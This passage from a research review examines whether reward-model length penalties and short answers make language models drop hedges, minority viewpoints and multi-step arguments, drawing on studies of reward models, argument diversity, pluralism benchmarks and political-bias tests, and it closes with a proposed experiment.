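A test on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that differ only in the language model that training starts from. Every result on the fixed answers is identical across the four cases, but the correction works in one and causes different kinds of harm in others. Researchers therefore have to examine the answers a model writes after training and measure several features besides length. None of the 30 published correction studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had done so fully.

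### How reward models score a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. All five reward models scored hedged answers lower overall. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points (range 9 to 31). On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 46% of the time.

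A reward model should at least score a wrong answer higher when it admits doubt. Skywork Llama 8B did so in only 2.4% of cases on MMLU. The hedge added seven words to each answer, so these reward models penalized doubt even when it made the answer longer. Applying the linear correction to doubt instead of verbosity removed nearly all of the penalty.

The bias may start with human raters, since Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that raters in preference datasets also mark down expressions of uncertainty. They cite further evidence that models write more when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and elaboration. A length penalty would then penalize the most uncertain answers most.

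This test used only an empty hedge, so it doesn't show whether reward models also mark down substantive qualifications, such as "in primary schools". A reward model could instead score those higher as useful detail. If so, training would favour specific claims over vague ones, which would help readers.

### How people rate an answer with two sides

Nobody seems to have tested whether reward models score an answer with several viewpoints higher or lower than a one-sided answer of the same length. The nearest evidence comes from human ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 7,434 US participants rated answers about 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-5.4 wrote one-sided answers for each side and balanced answers with one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The participants also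 rated five models' ordinary answers. The table shows average approval from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answers, range over five models | 0.59–0.64 | 0.61–0.72 |

People's approval of an answer fell only slightly when it included their opponents' case. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among opponents of legal abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants praised balanced answers more often than ordinary ones for impartiality, but less often for clarity and conciseness, so format and length may both have affected the ratings.

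How such ratings would affect training depends on how developers collect them. If the reward were average approval, a one-sided answer would beat the balanced one only if more than about 78% of raters agreed with its side. At 78%, the figures in the table give the one-sided answer an average approval of 0.78 × 0.745 + 0.22 × 0.475, or about 0.685, the same as the balanced answer.

Most preference training uses comparisons instead, and a comparison records which answer a person preferred but not by how much. Suppose 60% of raters oppose uniforms, and every rater prefers an answer that argues their own side to a balanced one. The anti-uniform answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the balanced answer, even though its average approval would be lower (0.64 against 0.685). A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour the majority's one-sided answer. Stray and colleagues showed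 each participant only one answer per issue, so their study doesn't show how people would choose between two.

Developers can also specify which qualities training rewards. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes the instructions for an LLM judge that scores answers from 0 to 5 during training. The highest score requires engaging with strong counterarguments, but the judge must mark an answer down if it splits into pro and con sections instead of doing what the user asked. This kind of reward leads a model to include opposing arguments in a persuasive essay, though mainly to rebut them.

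### Padding or arguments?

A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, but some tokens raise the reward model's score more than others. Training therefore favours keeping a sentence only if it raises the score by more than the penalty for its length. The table applies the penalties from the experiment to invented gains in score.

| Part of an answer about uniforms | Tokens | Gain in score | Net gain, λ = 4 | Net gain, λ = 8 |
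|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a complex topic" and similar padding | 10 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Uniforms reduce bullying, with a reason | 20 | 3.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| A note that the evidence covers only primary schools | 10 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| The full captive-market argument | 60 | 4.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 |

The mild penalty removes only the padding. The strong one also removes the caveat and the multi-step argument, even though that argument raises the score more than any other part. So a penalty that treats every token alike would skew which arguments appear rather than thin them all evenly. If raters also prefer familiar arguments, unfamiliar ones would be removed next.

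Some evidence suggests that length penalties used in actual training remove more than just padding. The strongest penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shortened answers by 17%. In the answers that Poddar and colleagues annotated, about 18% of the text was irrelevant. If the trained model's answers had a similar share of padding, it could have shortened them by 17% by cutting only padding, but its factual accuracy fell.

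Shorter answers may also leave out another person's side of a story. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. The paper cites a separate analysis of such answers, in which those endorsing the behaviour mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Agreement seems to need less explanation than disagreement, so a length penalty could favour it. However, these are only associations, and the study did not apply a length penalty.

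Rewarding content directly has drawbacks too. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model against checklists of what good answers should contain. About 90% of the checklist weight was on items that had to be present, and answers grew longer. Judges who didn't see the checklists rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that rewarding a model for covering a checklist of arguments about uniforms might get more of them into an answer while making the answer worse.

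A more promising approach is to let the reward for length depend on the question. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two standard ways of removing length from the reward. On requests where people preferred the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. Bu and colleagues' own method learns how much length should count for each request. An LLM judge preferred the model trained this way in 37% of cases and a model trained without any correction in 28%. The corrected model's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. A reward of this kind could favour a one-line answer about the capital of France and still allow ten arguments about uniforms, if the people who supplied the comparisons wanted to read them.

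## Do longer answers bring the missing arguments back?

Longer answers bring back some of the missing arguments, but only a few for the many words they add. In the experiment on length caps, answers of 300 to 500 words typically made only one or two more key points than answers of up to 100 words.

Longer answers don't always cover more. When Lai and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models on questions about the news, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the longest answers but covered no more of the reference facts than the 7-billion-parameter model. A model can also use the extra words to make the same arguments that every other model makes.

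### Five models, one argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. Of the human essays, 1,039 came from 195 debates in *Room for Debate*, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018 and invited several writers to answer each question. Their median length was 352 words. The other 448, with a median of 1,150 words, came from 61 *Boston Review* forums, in which contributors reply to a lead essay. Five leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays on the same topics.

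In the simplest version of the test, each model received only the debate question and wrote several essays independently. Gemini 3 Flash then extracted one main argument and a list of supporting arguments from each essay, and judged whether two arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. On 100 pairs of main arguments, its judgments matched each of two human annotators' judgments 93% of the time.

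The main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments that nobody else in the same group makes. A large group offers more chances of a match than a small one, so the researchers compare samples of equal size. If an argument has d matches in a group of n, the chance that it stands alone in a random sample of m arguments is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The unique rate is the average of these chances. Suppose nine people write about school uniforms and two of them argue that uniforms reduce bullying. In a sample of five, each of those two arguments has a C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 50% chance of standing alone. If five models all write about bullying, their unique rate is zero.

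| Measure | *New York Times* | *Boston Review* |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of human essays | 352 words | 1,150 words |
| Unique main arguments, people | 65.3% | 78.6% |
| Unique main arguments, models | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments, people | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Unique supporting arguments, models | 9.1% | 16.3% |

The rows on supporting arguments cover 16 debates and 16 forums, and compare essays whose main arguments were already similar.

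One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Other writers argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and not a neurosis.

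About 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with at least one person's, but someone who asked all five models for an essay would mostly get the same argument from each.

The real contrast is probably less extreme than 65.3% against 3.4%. Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument per model, which leaves out the rarer arguments the model sometimes makes. The human writers were also a selected group, since an editor who invites five people to debate a question has good reason to pick people who will disagree. Five members of the public might repeat one another more.

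### Why the longer essays don't settle the matter

The models' unique rate is five times as high in the *Boston Review* comparison as in the newspaper debates, but length may not be the reason. The two collections also differ in their writers, their topics and how the researchers sampled the models. For the newspaper debates, each model wrote as many essays as there were human writers, and for the forums it always wrote five. The forum replies also make more specific main arguments, which are less likely to match. The human rate rose by 13 points between the collections and the models' rate by 15, so something other than the models' use of extra words may have raised both. A test of length alone would give one model the same question at 350 and at 1,150 words.

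The longer human essays did not contain many more supporting arguments. In the supporting-argument comparison, newspaper essays averaged 4.6 and forum replies 5.2, although the typical reply is more than three times as long. Writers seem to use the extra space mostly to develop their points. The averages may also be close because Gemini tends to stop listing arguments at about five, however long the text is.

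After a supporting paragraph, the models were more likely than people to move on to a proposal. They did so 29.4% of the time in the newspaper debates, compared with 12.3% for people, and 17.7% of the time in the forums, compared with 7.2%. People followed support with more support about half the time in both collections, while the models did so 36.0% of the time in the newspaper debates and 29.7% in the forums. An argument with several steps needs support that builds on earlier support, so a writer who moves quickly to a proposal is more likely to skip steps.

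However, the paragraph labels behind these figures are rough. Two annotators agreed on the labels for only 54% of 83 sampled paragraphs, and Gemini matched the labels they agreed on 51% of the time. A second supporting paragraph may also add a separate reason instead of a further step.

People and models also used different kinds of supporting arguments. People more often named a specific case, such as the failure of flood protection during Hurricane Sandy, while models more often wrote that "research indicates" something or recommended a general principle that would fit many debates.

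The unique rate compares essays with one another, so it can't measure how many arguments a single answer contains. Each essay defended one case. A chatbot that lists arguments for and against uniforms might include points that would never be the theme of its essays.

### Asking for variety

Kim and colleagues tested a strongly worded request for different views. They told each model to write a set of essays as diverse as possible, varying the position, the central claim and the supporting arguments. Each set had as many essays as the debate had human writers, about five on average.

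The models did vary more. The share of a model's own main arguments that were unique rose to between 45% (GPT-5.5) and 82% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Essays on yes-or-no questions were also more balanced, with the share in favour falling from 56.1% to 49.6%, close to the human figure of 49.7%.

The range of arguments recovered less well. A typical model's essays covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones but still covered only 55%. Combining the essays from all five models raised coverage to 73.9% for the newspaper debates and 63.1% for the forums. Five 350-word essays from one model come to about 1,750 words, so five from each model come to nearly 9,000.

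The five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. On whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, every model produced the broad argument for better management and funding, but none produced one writer's proposal to raise entrance fees. On Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, none produced an argument for scepticism about the industry's push for more skilled-worker visas.

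This looks like the first of the three suspicions about brevity, that common views survive and rare ones disappear, but here it happens even with room for thousands more words. Part of the gap may be mechanical, because an argument that three people word in three ways gives a model three chances to match it. An argument that only one of five invited writers made is also not necessarily a minority opinion, since many people may favour higher park fees, for example.

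In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) found a similar pattern in creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope. Their five models reached typical human answers more easily than unusual ones, and each extra model added less than the one before. On the task about uses for objects, making the sampling more random raised the average share of human answers that a model reached from 21% to 50%, compared with 89% for a fresh sample of people. But more of the models' answers then fell outside the range of what people had said.

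Kim and colleagues also told the models which case to make. They gave each model a writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and the model had to produce the supporting reasons. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of those the people wrote themselves. Naming a neglected view therefore gets it into the answer, but not necessarily with the reasons its supporters would give.

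### Do evaluators prefer common arguments?

If answers with familiar arguments earn a higher reward, a length penalty could remove unfamiliar arguments first. Kim and colleagues found signs of such a preference. They used six automatic evaluators to score essays from 102 debates. In each debate, some essays shared a main argument with another essay and others had a unique one. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models trained on general preferences. The table shows the share of debates in which essays with a shared argument won most of their comparisons with essays that had a unique one.

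| Evaluator | Essays by people | Essays by models |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| LLM judge, general quality | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| LLM judge, checklist for each debate | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| LLM judge, quality of argument | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% |

Without any preference, the figures would be around 50%, and all but the 59.3% differ significantly from that. The two general reward models showed the same preference when they scored only the one-sentence main argument, so the length and polish of the essays can't fully explain the preference.

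The evaluators may prefer common arguments because those arguments are better, since a strong argument will occur to many people. The study did not measure quality independently. It also didn't train any models, so it can't show that rewarding common arguments in training caused models to present a narrow range. But a developer who trained a model with one of these evaluators would be rewarding common arguments, whatever the reason for the preference, and allowing longer answers would not change that.

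### Many short answers or one long one

In an older paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) took a more favourable view of long answers. They studied what happens when developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot. Earlier research had found that a chatbot's answers to the same question resemble one another more than a base model's do. Lake and colleagues argued that little of value is lost, because the chatbot's one long answer combines what the base model spreads over several short ones.

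They described this as a move between two kinds of pluralism. A model shows distributional pluralism when it expresses different views in different answers to the same question, and Overton pluralism when it presents all the reasonable views in a single answer. Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time.

Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a model now long obsolete. GPT-4 classified their answers to 434 short controversial questions as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model presented both sides far more often. For 50 broader questions, GPT-4 also rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. The material missing from the chat answers was mostly unhelpful.

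So one long answer can include views that would otherwise take several short answers. The experiment doesn't show that the extra length was the reason, because the same training also changed the style of the answers and the model's tendency to present both sides. Putting the views in one answer also didn't always save words. On the controversial questions, the chat answers were 11 times as long as the base answers, so one chat answer was more than twice as long as five base answers combined. On the broader questions, one chat answer was about a quarter shorter than five base answers.

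The paper conflicts with *Argument Collapse* less than its conclusion suggests. Lake and colleagues compared a chatbot with its own base model, so an argument that the base model never makes can't count as missing, a limit they acknowledge. Kim and colleagues compared models with people. A long answer might include nearly every argument a model tends to produce and still leave out many that people make. An answer also counts as "both" if it gives one argument for each side, which a 50-word answer about uniforms can do.

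### Training a model to cover more views

A developer can reward a model directly for including more views, rather than relying on longer answers to add them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* with a method called OP-GRPO. For each topic, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

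Each answer begins with a list of perspectives, one sentence each, followed by a summary in ordinary prose. A small program that compares the meaning of sentences scores the list in two ways:

- Coverage is the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer matches. Each reference can match only one item, so repeating a point earns nothing. The reward rises in steps from 0 to 1.5.
- Uniqueness is the share of the listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged. It earns up to 0.3.

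Following the format earns a further reward of up to 0.2. Suppose the reference list on uniforms has ten perspectives, and an answer lists six, five that match and one that repeats another. Coverage is 50%, which earns 0.9, and uniqueness is 83%, which earns 0.2. If the model replaces the repetition with a sixth matching perspective, their total rises from 1.1 to 1.5 without another line of text.

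The coverage reward reaches its maximum at 80%, so a model can leave out two of every ten perspectives without losing reward, even if it always leaves out the two that are hardest to think of.

The table shows how well the answers covered the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate model estimated how far each answer implied each perspective.

| Model | Plain request for an analysis | Request for several perspectives | After training |
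|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |

Small models beat GPT-5.4 after training, but the test favoured them. Its topics and references came from the same dataset as the training material, which describes everyday situations in terms of values, rights and duties. When the untrained models were asked for several perspectives, they were asked for historical, technical, economic and similar viewpoints instead, so they were partly answering a different question. A language model wrote the original references, and people only reviewed them.

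The trained Qwen3 8B lost its advantage over GPT-5.4 on an outside benchmark that measures whether an answer represents real users' opinions, scoring 0.428 to GPT-5.4's 0.441. The training still helped, since the untrained model scored 0.337 even when asked for several perspectives. Fu and colleagues had changed the judge's instructions so that an answer could score well by including a user's view among others.

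### Can coverage rise without more words?

Fu and colleagues present their trained models as covering more perspectives in fewer words. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 806 tokens when asked for several perspectives and 349 after training. But the 349 tokens include only the summary, not the list of perspectives that comes before it. In one published example, about playing video games when there is no work to do, that list has ten perspectives and about 290 words. If Llama's lists are similar in length, its full output after training is nearly as long as the 806-token answers.

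An app could hide the list, as many already hide a model's reasoning, and readers would then see only the summary. Whether the summary counts as short depends on the comparison. The trained Qwen2.5 3B's summaries averaged 327 tokens, twice the 162 tokens that the untrained model wrote for the plain request.

Two other results are better evidence that coverage can rise without more words. During training, the summaries covered more of the references while staying about the same length. The researchers also trained a version without the uniqueness reward, and its outputs kept growing while those of the standard version levelled off. Its longer outputs did not improve coverage, scoring 53.9 against the standard version's 54.6 on topics with five reference perspectives, and 42.1 against 42.3 on topics with ten.

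So a model that writes a few hundred tokens can learn to use them better, but a 50-word answer may not leave as much room for improvement. Fu and colleagues set no tight length limit, and their models had much to gain because they started with low coverage.

The perspectives were also brief and sometimes similar. In the video-game example, autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy all support the claim that people may spend their free time as they like. Seven of the ten perspectives favour playing. A score that counts perspectives equally would not reflect that imbalance, or whether the answer included any of the reasoning behind them.

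### Who reads to the end?

One clear advantage of a longer default is that users don't need to know what to ask for, but an argument in the last paragraph helps only those who read that far.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track where 59 crowd workers looked while reading answers from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They soon reached the end of short answers and went back over the text, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones. Some read steadily to the end, while others barely read the answer. The workers had to rate what they read, and the researchers excluded people who had looked at too little of it, so ordinary users may read less.

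People may not read far enough into a longer answer to see the added arguments. Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk studied people using Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The median user scrolled through only 30% of the summary, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. But people who search often want one fact, so someone who wants arguments about school uniforms might read further.

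A reader who stopped after 30% of a 400-word answer would have read 120 words, which could all be on one side, as with truncation. A balanced 100-word answer would have given them both sides, so a longer default can leave a hurried reader with a more slanted view than a short one. Starting the longer answer with a brief overview of both sides would avoid this.

People may still favour long answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study with 24 participants, the answers people chose were significantly longer than those they rejected. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone takes in the extra arguments.

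Longer answers also take more time. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations in which users compared two chatbots, and the median answer took 20 seconds to appear. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students who received longer replies from an AI tutor tended to show less understanding in their next message and more renewed confusion. Harder problems may have produced both the long replies and the confusion. But replies with concrete elaboration were associated with better understanding, even after allowing for length, which suggests that a worked example may justify a longer reply when a general explanation doesn't.

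### Prompts, training and a note of what is missing

Users can add a request for several views to any question, with no work from the developer. But this relies on users already suspecting that something is missing, and the gains were modest for the small models that Fu and colleagues tested. The more elaborate request in *Argument Collapse* recovered half of the human arguments, but in a set of essays that few people would read.

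Training for coverage moves that burden to the developer, who then needs a reference list for every kind of question. Whoever writes the list decides which views count toward the model's score. If a language model writes it, the list may lack arguments that models usually miss, and the trained model could then leave them out and still get a full score.

A fourth option is to keep the answer short and have it name what it omits. The 50-word answer about uniforms quoted earlier left out five of ten key points. It could end with this line:

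> Not covered here: comfort, sexism, conformity, creativity and whether uniforms save money.

The line has 12 words, nearly a quarter of a 50-word answer and enough space for two short arguments. But it names four topics that the answer doesn't mention and corrects the impression that the cost of uniforms is undisputed. One more word could invite the reader to ask about those topics. If the developer has a set of opinions to work from, a proportional method such as PROSE could help decide which points get a full sentence and which are only named.

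The evidence for this option is indirect. The Decoder reports that 88% of users in the study of Google's summaries tapped "Show more", so people do accept an offer of more text, but 86% only skimmed it. A list of named topics might work better than a general button, because a reader who cares about comfort could ask for a short answer on that alone. Researchers could test this by giving people the two versions and checking which arguments they recall.

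Naming a topic doesn't explain the argument. Readers who already know the objection will recognize it from the word "sexism", but someone who has never thought about compulsory skirts may not see the connection. The captive-market argument would be even harder to convey in a word or two. The model also can't report leaving out an argument it never thought of. Five models, in about 9,000 words combined, missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made, and the closing line would omit those too.

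## How can a length effect on viewpoints be measured?

To measure whether brevity favours some viewpoints, researchers need a list of viewpoints, a way to tell which ones an answer contains, and answers to the same questions at several lengths. Existing benchmarks list viewpoints and check answers against them, but don't vary their length. A newspaper's test of political bias, together with an attempt to replicate it, comes closer to a length experiment, though its results are easy to misread.

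### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let ordinary people define the viewpoints and decide whether an answer covers them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. The 1,208 participants were representative of the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each took three questions and, for each one:

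1. wrote their own view in up to 300 characters;
2. rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view;
3. voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike, choosing for each question the grouping that separated them best. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers it if the group's average rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved on average of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

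A model's score on a question is the share of viewpoints its answer covers. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the software found six viewpoints, and the answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that laws should be stricter, and about 5% held the second, a mixed position. The answer's unweighted score is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted score is 0.66 because most participants held one of the two viewpoints it covered. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints and scored zero on both versions.

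After adjustment for question difficulty, the models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. An answer that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better, with 0.53. So most models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. The cut-off may be partly responsible, because a two-sided answer that mentions everyone's view but gets a 3 from everyone is counted as covering nobody.

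Larger groups gave slightly higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25 between a group's size and its average rating. This weakly supports the suspicion that models favour majority views, but it doesn't measure the effect of brevity. If brevity made models favour majority views more, the correlation would be stronger for short answers than for long ones.

The paper doesn't state how long the answers were. Some came from Model Slant, a 2025 study in which about 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of models' answers. Its prompt set a word limit, so the low scores may partly reflect a lack of space. Length also affects another of the benchmark's figures. The unweighted score rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, but a reader would have to read all eight answers to benefit.

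The minority viewpoints also come from very few people. About 60 participants answered each question, so a view held by 5% belongs to three people. For a question about carbon emissions, the project page for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* shows groups of 49, 8 and 3 people. On gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 viewpoints, and the published scores imply that 11 belonged to one person each, so the unweighted score for that question depends mostly on how those 11 people felt about an answer.

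Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared viewpoint coverage for seven of the models with their Model Slant results on the 15 political questions. People had tended to judge the models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The two measures can disagree because an answer that makes one bland centrist point can seem neutral. But with seven models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about a third of the time.

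### Taking the checklist from a crowd

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit discussions. Its method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single claims, groups similar claims and checks how many of the groups a model's answer covers. In the study, answers covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief, so a length experiment should keep the user's opinion out of the prompt.

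A reviewer of the paper objected that the method mostly records whether a viewpoint is present, not how common it is. Reddit votes could partly show how common a viewpoint is, although Reddit users are not typical of the public. Model estimates would be a poor substitute, because the models in the study ranked viewpoints by popularity inaccurately.

An answer can also mention every viewpoint and still give some of them too little room. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured coverage and proportion separately in book reviews written by people and by models. Some models came close to covering the full range of human perspectives but still gave the rarer perspectives too small a share. A length experiment should count both the arguments in an answer and the words each one gets.

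### What a 30-word limit did

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* asked the models behind chatbots political questions from Model Slant and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments.

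A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes a replication with two of the models. Its author asked the models the questions with the newspaper's full prompt, then without the word limit, and then without any of the prompt's instructions. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
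|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the 30-word limit | about 80% | 38.0% |
| Same prompt without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |

The second row differs from the first only in its word limit, so this comparison is among the most direct evidence that brevity makes political answers more one-sided. For Claude, the limit more than doubled the share of left-only answers.

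The arguments left out were mostly right-leaning. In the newspaper's own test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 43% of Claude's answers were left-only, 57% gave both sides, and none were right-only. If Claude had dropped a side at random, about half of the one-sided answers would have been right-only.

Thinning, in which every kind of argument loses the same proportion, could produce a pattern that looks like skew. Suppose a long answer contains six left-leaning arguments and two right-leaning ones, and a tight limit leaves room for two, chosen at random. The short answer then contains only left-leaning arguments 54% of the time and only right-leaning ones 4% of the time, because the long answer already leaned left.

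The result matters whatever the mechanism, because readers of the short answers get a more one-sided picture. But researchers need to count individual arguments as well as sides to find out whether brevity adds a bias of its own.

Some of the newspaper's questions also had one side that few people support, such as whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, and leaving out that side is hardly a bias. The replication's author therefore also looked at only the questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On these questions, left-only answers with no instructions fell to 15.8% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude. The post doesn't report the effect of the word limit alone on these questions, which would be the more useful comparison.

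For GPT-5.5, the prompt's other instructions made more difference than the word limit. The author suspected the line "Do not give the essay a title", because it calls the answer an essay and essays often argue for one side, but the tests of single sentences were too small to be sure. The salience experiment by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used the same line at every length, so it could have made all their answers more one-sided but can't explain differences between answers with different word caps.

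### The same loss on three scales

Even a count of individual arguments can support different conclusions, depending on how researchers compare the losses. Suppose a majority argument appears in 90% of long answers and 60% of short ones, while a minority argument appears in 30% of long answers and 20% of short ones. The majority argument's rate falls by more percentage points (30 versus 10), but both rates fall by a third.

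| Measure of loss | Majority argument | Minority argument | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 67% | 67% | Thinning |
| Percentage points lost | 30 | 10 | Majority loses more |
| Log-odds lost | 1.79 | 0.54 | Majority loses more |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The majority argument's log-odds fall from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, a drop of 1.79. The minority argument's log-odds fall from −0.85 to −1.39, a drop of 0.54.

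Log-odds matter because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses them. A researcher who applied it to these figures would find that brevity disadvantages the majority argument more, even though both arguments kept two-thirds of their appearances.

Logistic regression can also make the opposite and more worrying mistake of missing a real difference. If the minority argument, too, lost 1.79 in log-odds, its frequency would fall from 30% to about 7%. It would appear only 22% as often as before, compared with 67% for the majority argument, yet the regression would show no difference in how length affected the two.

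None of these scales is wrong, but thinning is a matter of proportions, so a test for it has to compare proportions. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and publish the raw percentages so that others can calculate the results on the other scales.

### A design for the experiment

The following experiment would test all three suspicions about brevity, that it favours majority views, flat claims and one-step arguments.

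1. Choose questions on which people really disagree, and balance them so that "yes" isn't usually the answer of the same political side.
2. List the arguments for each question, and label each one with its prevalence, its word cost and its number of steps.
3. Put every question to every model with no cap and with caps of 400, 200, 100 and 50 words. Send the requests in random order, so that an unannounced update to a model doesn't affect just one cap. Keep the other instructions neutral and avoid the word "essay".
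4. Repeat each request 20 times.
5. Record the length of each answer and whether it asserts, dismisses or omits each argument.
6. Test whether the share of appearances that an argument keeps depends on its labels.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used the ArgKP dataset, which has 28 topics and 243 key points. With the same dataset and eight models, this design requires 22,400 answers and about 194,000 judgements, a little over three times the size of their experiment.

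Most of the increase comes from the repetitions. With five runs, the estimated inclusion rate of an argument that appears 30% of the time has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and 20 runs halve that. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan resampled their five runs to check how much their results depended on chance. Key points stayed in the same tier 84% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time in the marginal tier, which contains points a model asserts only occasionally. A test of neglected arguments depends heavily on such points.

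#### Labelling the arguments

ArgKP links key points to short arguments that crowd workers wrote, so researchers can measure how prevalent a key point is by counting the arguments that match it. If 60 people wrote that uniforms reduce bullying and 4 wrote that they are sexist, the bullying argument is more prevalent.

Such counts measure how readily an argument comes to mind, not how many people find it convincing. They also describe the crowd workers rather than the public. A survey asking a representative sample whether they agree with each key point would measure support more directly, and researchers could check whether both measures lead to the same conclusion.

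Researchers would still have to choose whose opinions count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use an invented example to show why a single overall figure can mislead. Two groups are the same size, and option A is preferred by 80% of one and 20% of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Similarly, an argument that is rare in the whole population may be the main one in a religious community, and a prevalence label based on everyone would not show that.

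To measure how many words an argument needs, researchers could ask several writers to state it as briefly as possible for a reader who has never heard it, then take the median word count. Counting the words that models use for the argument would be circular, because models use fewer when the cap is tight. To measure the number of steps, people could count the premises that a reader needs. ArgKP's key points are all one-line claims, so the list would also need longer arguments, such as the one about captive markets for blazers, and claims with substantive qualifications.

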